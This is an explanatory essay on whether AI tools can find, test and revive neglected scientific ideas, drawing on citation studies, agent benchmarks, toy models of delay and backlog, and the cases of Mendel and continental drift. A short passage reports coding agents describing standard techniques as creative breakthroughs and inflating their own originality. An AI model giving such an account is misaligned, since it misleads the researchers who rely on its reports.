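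An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, reached 95% with the same method, perhaps partly because its ideas were vaguer. Its ideas averaged 6.5 on a generality scale from 0 to 12, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1. Across all the forecasts rated this way, about 21% of the narrowest ideas had a match, compared with 41% of the broadest. A forecast such as "researchers will make models more reliable" will nearly always come true, but it doesn't help anyone choose what to work on. Even a precise forecast of what researchers will work on would steer a search away from ideas they will neglect.

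In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models could predict scientific discoveries. They based their questions on 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026. When asked which of four approaches would achieve a given advance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2% of the time. When asked whether a specific advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49.1% of the time. No model scored above 53% on these date questions, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

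One question was whether a method would show by December 2025 that certain compounds strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without further affecting breathing or the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific finding had a low base rate. The reasoning was sensible, but the result did appear. The model then answered yes to a false, altered version of the claim.

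The models' failure to predict whether a result would appear by a given date is weak evidence that they can't recognize valuable neglected ideas, because timing depends on funding and luck as well as on whether the idea is sound. They did well at choosing the right approach from four options, which is closer to what a search for such ideas requires. But a real search doesn't start with a shortlist that is sure to contain the answer.

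A related test, *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026), gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main idea of a later paper that built on both. A small open model's answers averaged 4.75 out of 10 for similarity to the real idea, which means they had roughly the right topic but not the actual contribution. Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model, did about as well. After training on this task, the small model scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. But the models were given the right two papers, and finding those among millions is most of the work.

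### Surprise as a signal

Perhaps the ideas worth reviving are those that surprised their field. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured surprise by how badly a language model predicts the words of a paper's abstract. If the abstract has N words (strictly, fragments of words) and the model gives the i-th one a probability p_i based on the words before it, its perplexity is

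$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It would be 9 if the model gave every word a probability of one in nine. Zhang and Evans used five open models to compute the perplexity of more than two million papers published after the models' training data ended. With one of these models, ordinary research articles averaged 9.15, while papers on three lists of the year's breakthroughs averaged between 11.0 and 12.3.

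Retracted articles averaged 12.1, about the same as the celebrated ones. In the natural and social sciences, surprising papers were also more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. High perplexity thus identifies unusual papers but doesn't show whether they are right. It might serve as a first filter, but a search of neglected papers would turn up many worthless oddities, and the filter would pass them along with the good ones.

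The study's evidence on impact is also short-term. Surprising papers received fewer early citations, as one would expect of future sleeping beauties, but most of the papers were at most two years old, so it is too early to know which of them will matter decades from now.

### Models that have already read the answer

We can't wait decades for every test, so models can be tested on the past instead, but this creates a problem called leakage, in which information from after the test date gets into the model. A modern model would rate Mendel's 1866 paper very highly because it was trained on a century of textbooks based on that paper. The same training would make the paper unsurprising to the model.

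Restricting a model's search tool to old papers doesn't remove what the model learned from newer ones during training. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system for proposing research ideas, allowed searches only of papers from before January 2026. To test for memorized content, the team gave each of its five models only the titles of ten later papers and asked for the papers' contents. The team still regards leftover memory as a limitation, because nobody can fully control what a model has stored.

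Leakage doesn't always make much difference. The models that Wu and colleagues tested did about equally well on discoveries from before and after their training data ended, except when guessing dates. But leakage is a much bigger problem for a famous rediscovery than for a minor recent result, because so many later texts repeat the famous one.

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before a given date. Tshitoyan's team did this for materials science with small networks, which need little data. Doing it with larger models takes considerable care. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that even the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments for the model, can leak information. If it was built from modern text, a word that became common only after the cutoff may have its own fragment, which hints that the word will matter. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language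 Models* (2025) applies the same cutoff to both the initial training on general text and the later training on examples that teach a model to follow instructions. Otherwise, a model first trained only on Victorian books would still learn about the present from modern examples in the second stage.

It is also hard to prove that no later text leaked into such a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models trained on historical text and tests them with questions about 2,344 historical events. The models mostly fail on events after their cutoff, as they should if nothing leaked. But a model that also knows little about earlier events might fail because it is weak, so its ignorance of later ones doesn't prove that there was no leak.

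Nobody seems to have used a date-limited language model to pick out neglected papers. For a convincing test, researchers could train a model on text up to, say, 1960, have it rank all the papers from the 1940s that had hardly any citations by then, and count how many later sleeping beauties it put near the top. The ranking would have to include all of these papers, because a test on equal numbers of good and bad papers would repeat the problem with Dey's test. The model would also have far less training text than a modern one, so a poor result might only reflect that shortage.

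### The pull of famous papers

AI could also make neglect worse by directing everyone to the same well-known work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) asked ten models for references and checked which ones existed. Among the real ones, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 across models, while typical papers in the same fields had between 50 and 100. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, since a model that answers from memory will get famous references right more often and invent obscure ones.

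That explanation doesn't work when the model is given the papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models were given 30 papers, without citation counts, and could cite at most ten. They still concentrated their citations on the same few papers far more than chance would predict, and they never cited some papers they had been given about thirteen times. Experts who did 53 of the same tasks showed no comparable effect. A search tool built on such a model might find a neglected paper and then leave it out of the answer.

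*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which models favoured highly cited papers, prestigious journals and recent work. The preference for recent work conflicts with *Citing Less Critically*, which found that models choose older references than people do. The results probably depend on the task.

The best-known evidence of narrowing concerns scientists' use of AI in general. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics, according to Physics World. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI publish about three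 times as many papers as those who don't and receive almost five times as many citations. But it also reports that the range of topics scientists study shrinks by 4.63% with the adoption of AI, and their engagement with one another falls by 22%.

Much of this work used AI to analyse data rather than to search the literature, and today's language models did not exist for most of the period. AI may also have spread first in fields with plenty of data, where research was already concentrated. So the study provides little evidence about what a tool for finding neglected papers would do. It does show that individual scientists can gain from a technology while their field becomes narrower.

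Other AI tools have had the opposite effect. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after the release of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on other proteins. Early drug development had not shifted in the same way. AlphaFold supplied a missing complement, a predicted structure, for thousands of little-studied proteins at once, which a tool that only recommends papers cannot do.

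### Searching for obscure work on purpose

Users can tell a search tool to favour obscure papers, for example by excluding everything with more than ten citations or asking for work from before 1980 in journals outside the field. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary by the research group behind the *Nature* study, similarly calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise".

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether such instructions lead to more valuable finds. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) review some related evidence in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*. Ordinary search returns the papers most similar to the query, which tends to keep a model's ideas close to well-studied topics. A system that instead followed links between ideas in a graph scored 3.83 for novelty, compared with 2.44 for a model without it. But its designers were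 not trying to find obscure papers, and Si's experiment showed that a high novelty score doesn't guarantee that an idea works. Sourati and Evans still come closest to a direct test. Their program could move some way towards materials that scientists were likely to miss, but beyond that point the materials' computed quality declined.

Excluding well-cited papers from a search also lowers the base rate of valuable ideas, because citations are a poor but not useless guide to value. The last row of the table covers papers that have gone ten years with hardly any citations. Among these, a filter like Dey's would flag about 900 papers for every late success it found. The Erdős searches avoided this problem because each began with a precise question, which ruled out almost every paper at once.

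## How much AI could shorten the delays

Before a neglected idea comes into use, somebody has to find it and see what it is good for, test whether it works, wait for anything it needs that doesn't exist yet, and persuade other people to adopt it. AI can speed up some of these stages far more than others.

### The slowest stage sets the limit

Consider an invented idea that comes into use 20 years after publication. For the first 12 years, an instrument it needs doesn't exist. Another 5 years pass before anyone notices that the idea has become usable, and testing it takes 3 more. To keep the sum simple, the field adopts the idea as soon as it passes the test. If AI makes finding ten times as fast and testing twice as fast, the delay in years becomes

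$$12+\frac{5}{10}+\frac{3}{2}=14$$

Cutting finding and testing from 8 years to 2 shortens the whole delay by only 30%. Even if both steps took no time, 12 years would remain. Making the search a hundred times as fast instead of ten times would save only about five more months. The longest stage that AI can't speed up therefore limits how much the delay can shrink, and better search tools soon make little difference.

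If finding the idea took 12 of the 20 years and waiting for a complement took 5, the same speed-ups would cut the total to 7.7 years. The saving therefore depends mostly on whether an idea lacks attention or a complement.

Stages can also overlap. Suppose somebody finds the paper in year 5, but the instrument doesn't become available until year 12. Finding the paper in year 1 would then save no time, unless the reader set out to build the instrument.

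### Testing ideas that are software

In machine learning, testing an idea mostly means writing code, training a model and measuring the result. An AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor) can in principle do all three.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks given to them by the company's researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varies by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run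 checks* (2026) contrasts that success rate with a 75% failure rate on complex programming for inference, the running of trained models.

Testing an old idea usually takes several such tasks. If a test takes five tasks in a row, and an agent has an independent 46% chance of completing each, it completes all five only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02). So for now, a person usually has to step in. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration*, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

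Even with this help, agents could shorten testing considerably, because one researcher can run many of them at once. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, though this doesn't measure how useful their work was. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgment and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's main models, came from people. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next version.

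OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It names computing power as another limit. The arithmetic of the invented case also applies here, to the steps within a single test.

Fast testing also carries a risk for old ideas, because a programming mistake can make a good idea look bad. If an agent tests 100 neglected ideas, ten of which are good, and makes an unnoticed mistake in a fifth of the programs, it will probably reject about two of the good ideas. The recorded failures may then discourage others from trying those ideas again.

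### Agents that search for better designs

Several research teams have built agents that carry out the whole cycle of proposing, programming and testing. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, which looks for better forms of linear attention. It started from DeltaNet, which uses the delta-rule version of fast weights, and had about 150 notes on roughly 100 papers in the field. Language models proposed a design, wrote the code, trained a small model, analysed the result and used the lessons in the next proposal.

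ASI-Arch ran 1,773 such experiments in about 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or less than six hours each. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet. The team tested about 150 of these designs in models 17 times as large, and 105 beat the existing designs. It then trained five at an even larger scale. The best averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The gain is small, but a system that can try a design in a few hours clearly shortens this kind of testing.

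*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same numbers of experiments and successful designs, so it presumably describes the same search. It also applies the method to preparing training data and designing training algorithms.

*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edits the training program of a small language model and stops unpromising runs early. The paper argues that computing power, not researchers' time, will limit how quickly such agents make discoveries. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that ScientistTwo, a system from Google, improved on the published method for 86 of 107 problems taken from conference papers.

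### Whether an agent has revived an old idea

These searches don't demonstrate the revival of a dormant idea. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each component in ASI-Arch's designs. The model attributed 51.7% to the literature, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thought. But that literature was a collection of the specialty's seminal papers, not neglected ones. The 105 best designs mostly relied on proven components and rarely used unusual ones, such as mechanisms inspired by physics. People had already revived the delta rule and fast weights before the search began.

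*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer search that comes closer. The researchers gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra profiles of different specialties, such as data compression, dynamical systems and the statistics of tracking moving targets. The agents started from a descendant of DeltaNet and tested 63 designs in 80 rounds. They found one that beat the starting design in every category of test at the larger of two scales.

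One step came from an agent whose profile covered adaptive filtering, a branch of signal processing. The delta rule moves a stored value by

$$\beta\,|k|^2\,(v-Wk)$$

where v − Wk is the error in the value stored under key k. If the key has length 1, the value moves a fraction β of the way to its target. Another agent had proposed shifting the keys, which changes their lengths. For a key of length 2 and β = 0.5, the value would move by twice the error and end up as far from the target as before, on the other side. The adaptive-filtering agent divided the correction by |k|², which restores the intended step.

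This correction is standard in adaptive filtering, so the agent transferred a known technique between fields rather than reviving a neglected one. The design's other main part, an additional memory vector, built on a 2026 paper. Still, the transfer resembles the cross-field connections that people often miss. The team's search score reached 1.04 with the specialist profiles and 0.54 without them, but this compares only one run of each.

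An AI agent's account of where an idea came from is unreliable. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found that agents routinely present well-established techniques as creative ideas. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly treated a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training as a breakthrough. The agents also began with varied ideas but later spent most of their effort refining whatever had worked.

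To demonstrate a revival, researchers would have to identify an old paper that hardly anyone had used, show from the agent's records that the agent drew on it, and show that the borrowed idea caused the improvement. They could give 100 neglected machine learning papers from the 1990s to a system like ScientistTwo, along with 100 ordinary papers from the same years for comparison. Records of failed attempts would also be useful, because a later agent could check whether the reason for a failure still applies. According to *NeoResearch* (2026), which describes an agent that designs forecasting models, an earlier system called NADER keeps its experience of failed designs as well as successful ones.

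### Laboratories, patients and telescopes

Outside computing, a test takes at least as long as the process it measures. Robots can do some of the experimental work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments, ran them and interpreted the results. Its successor, Eve, worked on early-stage drug discovery. A self-driving laboratory uses the results of one set of experiments to choose the next, without waiting for a person to plan it. This removes idle time between experiments but does not shorten the time yeast needs to grow.

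AI can save more time where the data already exist. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code per run, mainly to analyse data. Scientists who worked with it estimated that one run did work that would have taken them six months. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate.

Old measurements can also be worth revisiting. Asia Research News' *Rediscovering Science* reports on a review of catalysts, battery electrolytes and hydrogen storage from Tohoku University in Japan. The researchers want to connect data from old papers with simulations and new experiments. A reliable old measurement could make a new one unnecessary, although a newly predicted material would still need a laboratory test.

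Tests on patients are harder to speed up. Even in a pandemic, baricitinib took months to reach emergency authorisation after BenevolentAI's two-day search. A search ten times as fast would have saved less than two days.

Astronomers may have to wait even longer, and analyzing the data faster would hardly shorten the wait. To see a planet with a 12-year orbit pass in front of its star three times, they must watch for 24 years, unless older observations happen to have captured an earlier pass.

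### Missing pieces that AI can supply

The invented case assumed that the 12-year wait for an instrument would not change. If AI could halve that wait, the total delay would fall from 14 years to 8. That would save another 6 years, as much as the improvements in finding and testing combined. Whether AI can halve the wait depends on what is missing.

AI could now plausibly shorten delays caused by a missing proof. OpenAI's *Milestone*, a page listing the company's research landmarks, includes the refutation of the unit distance conjecture. A system that can do this might also find a theorem that makes an old idea testable, as Bell's did. This would be easier if someone had already asked the right question, as Erdős had about unit distances, but nobody had posed Bell's theorem as a problem before Bell.

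AI can also write missing code. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes research on systems that turn papers into runnable programs, which would help with old methods published without usable software. Sometimes the missing software requires a new algorithm, such as the parallel method that made the delta rule fast enough for large language models. Agents that write programs and measure their speed could well find such algorithms.

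Simulations and predictions, such as AlphaFold's protein structures, can replace some experiments, but they are useful only as far as researchers have checked them against measurements. Computing could not have given Philip Wallace a sheet of graphene in 1947, although a better theory might have suggested how to make one. Long short-term memory needed faster chips and more data, which took an industry years to produce.

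### Getting people to adopt the result

A successful test may not persuade anyone. Neural network researchers were slow to take up backpropagation even after Rumelhart had described it to them. AI might help by producing working demonstrations, which are easier to judge than a proposal. It can also write the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that a manuscript by a system called The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a machine learning workshop. However, the workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and publication doesn't show that an idea will be adopted, since dormant ideas were published too.

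Faster testing may instead create a queue at this last stage. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a system that drew about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and selected 77 results by automated grading. Experts reviewed only 15 of them, and the team later found that one result was already known. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with such agents, still leaves people to verify results, confirm their originality and decide which ones merit publication. Computer-checked proofs remove part of this burden in mathematics, but most other fields have no equivalent. In those fields, a tenfold increase in promising results could mostly lengthen the wait for expert review.

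### A burst from the backlog

Faster revival would also release ideas that have already piled up. Suppose that usable dormant ideas, meaning those that no longer lack a complement, arrive at a rate of b a year. Each one has the same chance λ of being taken up in any year. If N ideas are waiting, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=b-\lambda N$$

The backlog stops changing at N = b/λ, when ideas leave as fast as they arrive. With b = 10 and λ = 1/20, an idea waits 20 years on average, the backlog settles at 200, and the field takes up 10 ideas a year.

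Now suppose AI raises λ fivefold, to 1/4. Uptake jumps to 200 × 1/4 = 50 ideas a year. But this drains the backlog towards its new level of 40, and uptake falls along with it. After t years, the number taken up per year is

$$U(t)=10+40\,e^{-t/4}$$

| Years after the change | Ideas taken up per year | Extra ideas so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 101 |
| 8 | 15 | 138 |
| 12 | 12 | 152 |
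| 20 | 10 | 159 |

The excess falls to about 37% of its size every 4 years (a time constant of 4 years). In total, the burst yields 40 × 4 = 160 extra ideas, which equals the drop in the backlog from 200 to 40. Afterwards the field again takes up 10 ideas a year, because only 10 arrive. Each idea now waits 4 years instead of 20, and that benefit lasts, but faster revival alone raises the yearly number only temporarily. Even instant revival could release no more than the 200 ideas in the backlog.

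A fivefold increase is also slightly more than the hypothetical example would produce. In that example, the time between an idea becoming usable and being used falls from 8 years to 2. With 10 new ideas a year, the backlog would shrink from 80 ideas to 20, so 60 extra ideas would be put to use.

These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured b or λ for any field. The model also assumes that AI's effect arrives all at once, that new ideas keep arriving at the same rate, and that all ideas are equally valuable and equally likely to be taken up, regardless of age. A gradual improvement would spread the burst over more years and lower its peak. If AI tools overlooked or wrongly rejected half of the good ideas, and those ideas waited as long as before, the burst would yield 80 extra ideas instead of 160. Van Raan's counts suggest that papers become less likely to be recognised the longer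 they are neglected, so the oldest ideas in the backlog may be particularly hard to revive.

### What would make the effect last

A larger supply of usable ideas could produce a lasting rise in uptake. If b rose from 10 to 15 a year, uptake would eventually settle at 15. An idea joins the usable backlog when its last missing complement arrives, so AI could raise b by supplying complements. AI-written papers could also add to the supply if some of them contain good ideas that nobody has time to read about.

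Faster revival would also have a permanent effect if ideas otherwise disappeared. The basic model assumes that every idea is taken up eventually, but some may be lost for good, for example because the only copy of a report goes missing or the technology it would have improved becomes obsolete. If a fraction μ of the backlog is lost each year, long-run uptake is

$$U=b\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}$$

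With μ = 1/20, uptake before AI is 5 ideas a year, and half of all good ideas are lost. Raising λ to 1/4 permanently lifts uptake to about 8.3 a year. The benefit therefore depends on how many valuable papers nobody would ever have found, and citation counts can't measure that number. An idea that someone later re-derives doesn't count as lost, although reviving the original would have saved that effort.

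The same formula applies to a growing literature, with the yearly growth rate in place of μ. If the supply of ideas grows by 5% a year, a field with a 20-year average wait takes up only half as many ideas each year as arrive, because it is taking up ideas from earlier years, when fewer were produced. With a 4-year wait, it takes up about 83% as many as arrive, and the advantage lasts as long as the growth continues.

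Revived ideas can also lead to new ones, but faster revival may still raise uptake only temporarily. Suppose every two revivals eventually add one new idea to the usable backlog, on average. If 10 original ideas also enter the backlog each year, long-run uptake is 20 ideas a year, whether the wait is 20 years or 4. Faster revival would make uptake grow indefinitely only if each revived idea led to more than one further usable idea, which might happen for a while when an idea opens up a new field.

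## Whether a revived idea can change a paradigm

A laboratory can adopt a forgotten recipe as a tool without changing its theories. A paradigm shift, as Kuhn described it, requires a rival approach, a crisis, and a community willing to change its standards. A neglected paper can provide all or part of the rival approach, but not the other two conditions.

Most revived ideas don't come close to changing a paradigm. The 1958 recipe for graphite oxide became useful again after physicists isolated graphene, but it didn't overturn any theory. Even breakthroughs usually leave the paradigm in place. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) cites research finding that most breakthroughs answer a question people were already asking and fit the current literature, so they belong to normal science.

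### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants that differed in one trait, such as yellow or green seeds. The hybrids all had yellow seeds, but when they fertilised themselves, about a quarter of the next generation had green ones. Mendel reasoned that a hybrid carries one factor for each colour and passes on either with equal probability. This makes four combinations equally likely: yellow–yellow, yellow–green, green–yellow and green–green. Yellow masks green, so three of the four look yellow.

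Historians have challenged much of the usual account of Mendel's 1866 paper. In that account, given for example in *Johann Gregor Mendel*, hardly anyone understood the paper until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich Tschermak independently got the same results. *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics* (Gliboff, 2015) reports that the journal had over 300 subscribers and that major European research libraries held copies. *The Reification of Mendel* (Brannigan, 1979) lists several citations from before 1900. A German handbook on plant hybrids cited the paper 15 times in 1881 and mentioned the constant ratios. But readers took Mendel's paper for one more report that hybrids tend to revert to the parental forms, which breeders already knew.

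Brannigan argues that this was a fair reading, because Mendel was asking whether crossing could produce new species, an old question among people who studied hybrids. But by 1900, Darwin's theory of inheritance was failing, and biologists disagreed about whether evolution works through small, continuous differences or through jumps. William Bateson, who believed in jumps, saw that Mendel's sharply distinct traits supported his side. In Brannigan's view, the same work was normal science in 1866 and relatively revolutionary in 1900.

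Gliboff adds that Mendel's contemporaries knew too many counterexamples. Some willow hybrids bred true instead of splitting into the parental types, and so did hawkweed hybrids that Mendel himself produced. In 1902 the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon collected such cases to refute Mendel's laws. Bateson, Correns and their allies treated many of the same cases as puzzles to solve within Mendel's framework. When Correns found traits that tended to be inherited together, which contradicted one of Mendel's rules, he proposed that their factors were linked and kept the rest of the theory. The two sides shared most of the facts but disagreed about whether exceptions refuted the theory or called for more research, which comes close to what Kuhn meant by a change of standards.

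It is less clear that Mendel's paper caused the change. The three botanists had seen the ratios in their own experiments during the 1890s. De Vries announced the result first, without mentioning Mendel. Correns received a copy of de Vries's paper on 21 April 1900 and had his own ready by the next evening. He was too late to claim the result himself, but by calling it "Mendel's Law" he denied de Vries the credit too. Brannigan thinks this was perhaps the most important step in making Mendel the founder of genetics. Moore, in *The “Rediscovery” of Mendel’s Work*, also attributes the fame of Mendel's paper mainly to the priority dispute.

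Gliboff gives the paper itself more credit. Breeders had often seen such patterns, but Mendel's supporters needed his suggestion that they start from these simple cases and extend the explanation step by step. Mendel gave them "a theory to work on". This seems right, since de Vries had the same ratios but wrote to Bateson in 1901 that Mendelism was an exception to the general rule of crossing. He considered his own theory of mutations more important. Without Mendel's paper, the new field might have formed around de Vries's theory.

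Mendel's case shows that an old paper can help to found a paradigm, but also that retrieval alone may achieve little. Correns, a specialist in the subject, seems to have read the paper in 1896 without making much of it. He saw its importance only after doing his own crosses, and perhaps because he had a rival. Anyone with a garden could have repeated the experiments in 1866, but biologists lacked a question that made the results important.

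### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America and the similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Many geologists instead explained the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk.

Geologists knew Wegener's idea well, and American oil geologists held a symposium on it in 1926. Their main objection was that no known force could push continents through solid ocean floor. Wegener had also concluded from poor measurements that Greenland was moving hundreds of times faster than it is. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in the hot rock below could carry the continents, but nobody could test this at the time.

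The decisive evidence came from the sea floor. Around 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at underwater ridges and moves away on both sides. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews worked out how to test this. Cooling lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times, so a spreading sea floor should carry matching magnetic stripes on both sides of a ridge. If each side moves at 2 cm a year, the boundary left by the last reversal, about 780,000 years ago, should lie roughly 16 km from the ridge on each side. By 1966 ship surveys had found convincing examples of this symmetry, and within a few years most earth scientists accepted that continents move.

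Geologists in 1930 already knew Wegener's book, so a machine that recommended it would not have helped them. In the early 1960s, a machine might have saved a year or two by combining magnetic reversals, Hess's proposal and a map of magnetic stripes on the sea floor, which were all available by then. But the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley made the same connection as Vine and Matthews, and two journals rejected his paper.

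Geologists revived Wegener's conclusion that continents move but replaced his mechanism. He had imagined continents ploughing through the ocean floor, while in plate tectonics they move along with it.

### Do unusual papers have to wait?

Mendel and Wegener are famous partly because their stories are striking. Large citation studies can test whether unusual work tends to gain recognition late.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and weighted its novelty score by how distant the two journals were. Only 11% of articles were novel. Highly novel articles, those scoring in the top 1% of their field, had 40% higher odds than comparable conventional ones of being among the most-cited 1% over 14 years. In the first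 three years, however, they were less likely to be in that group. Moderately novel articles gained an advantage only after at least nine years. Novel articles also tended to become highly cited in other fields, not necessarily in their own.

*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* looks at concepts instead of journals. It treats the topics of 34 million papers as a network where two topics become linked when a paper first combines them. A paper opens a gap if its new link completes a ring of topics that has no links across the middle. In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a route-finding problem. Earlier papers had connected DNA computing to such problems indirectly, through three other topics, so his direct link completed a ring of five. In 1997 another paper closed the gap by linking DNA computing to one of the topics on the far side of the ring.

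Only 0.84% of papers open a gap. In their first five years, these papers received 6.1% fewer citations than papers that combined no new topics, but over twenty years they received 31.4% more. The change from fewer to more citations came after about eight years.

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed 43 million papers, along with patents and software. (*Nature* published a version in 2019.) Papers with one or two authors had an average beauty coefficient four times that of papers with ten. Small teams also tended to build on older and less popular work. This suggests that they are the most likely to revive a neglected idea, although their older references may just reflect the topics they choose.

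All three studies support the same conclusion, but the typical delays are much shorter than Mendel's. Unusual combinations of journals or topics are only a rough sign of new ideas, and most unusual papers never change a field's standards.

### The disruption index

Wu, Wang and Evans needed a way to tell papers that replace earlier work from papers that extend it. They used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had developed for patents:

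$$D=\frac{N_i-N_j}{N_i+N_j+N_k}$$

Here N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_k is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when later papers cite the paper but none cite its references.

Suppose 60 later papers cite a study but none of its sources, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the sources. Then D = (60 − 20)/200 = 0.2, which counts as disruptive. Suppose the study had also cited a standard textbook. If 30 of the 60 papers also cite that textbook, and so do 300 papers outside the original 200, D becomes (30 − 50)/500 = −0.04, so the extra reference makes the study look like an extension of earlier work.

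By this measure, solo authors were 72% more likely than teams of five to write a highly disruptive paper. Gap-opening papers also ranked higher, but by only 2.1 percentile points.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute the small-team result largely to larger teams citing more references, which tends to lower the index. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive. Their new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores, separates prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the original does.

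Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the new index makes nearly every great paper look disruptive. Their example is a Nobel-winning 1995 experiment that produced a new state of matter in sodium soon after another team had produced it in rubidium. The original index gives the experiment −0.55, as expected for work that extends an earlier result, and the new one gives it +0.61. They also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that larger teams were still more likely to produce strongly developmental work.

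Neither index did as well as a plain citation count in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026), which tested eight versions on 10.7 million papers, some of them linked to major prizes or lists of breakthroughs. On average, the original index ranked an honoured paper above an ordinary one 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Huang and Xie's version did so 88% of the time, and the citation count 95%. This test is imperfect too, because prizes reward importance, which isn't the same as disruption.

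Larrègue and Gingras reject the approach entirely. In the data they examined, Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of disruptive papers, compared with 26.9% for China. They doubt that the high shares reflect scientific breakthroughs and suggest that researchers there may be replacing international references with local ones. In their view, the index detects a change in what people cite, which can have many causes besides a paradigm shift.

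Researchers also dispute whether science as a whole is becoming less disruptive, as a well-known 2023 study claimed. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets a disruption score of 1 once somebody cites it, and old database entries often lack their references. According to VUB, the Brussels university whose researchers raised this problem, correcting for it removes almost the entire decline. INSEAD, the business school of the study's lead author, says that a large decline remains even with the critics' own data and model. While this is unsettled, it would be unwise to argue that science needs AI to restore a lost capacity for revolutions.

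The index is also a poor tool for finding revivals that changed a field. If a new paper brings back an old one and later authors cite the two together, the new paper scores as an extension of earlier work. Correns's 1900 paper would probably have scored low for this reason, since he cited Mendel's paper and named the law after him.

### Late citation and lost time

Novel papers may gain recognition late because they depend on complementary advances that come later. If so, reading the papers sooner would not bring a paradigm shift forward.

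The study of knowledge gaps gives the example of optical coherence tomography, which uses light to make detailed images of tissue. The method appeared in 1991 in *Science*, one of the most widely read journals in the world, yet it took over a decade to become standard in eye clinics. Engineers presumably had to build reliable machines and doctors had to learn what the images meant, and better search would have done little to speed up either.

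The studies also have a selection problem. They compare papers after their fate is known, and the ones with a late burst of citations succeeded under conditions that arose later. Mendel's paper, for example, succeeded in a debate that began after he wrote it.

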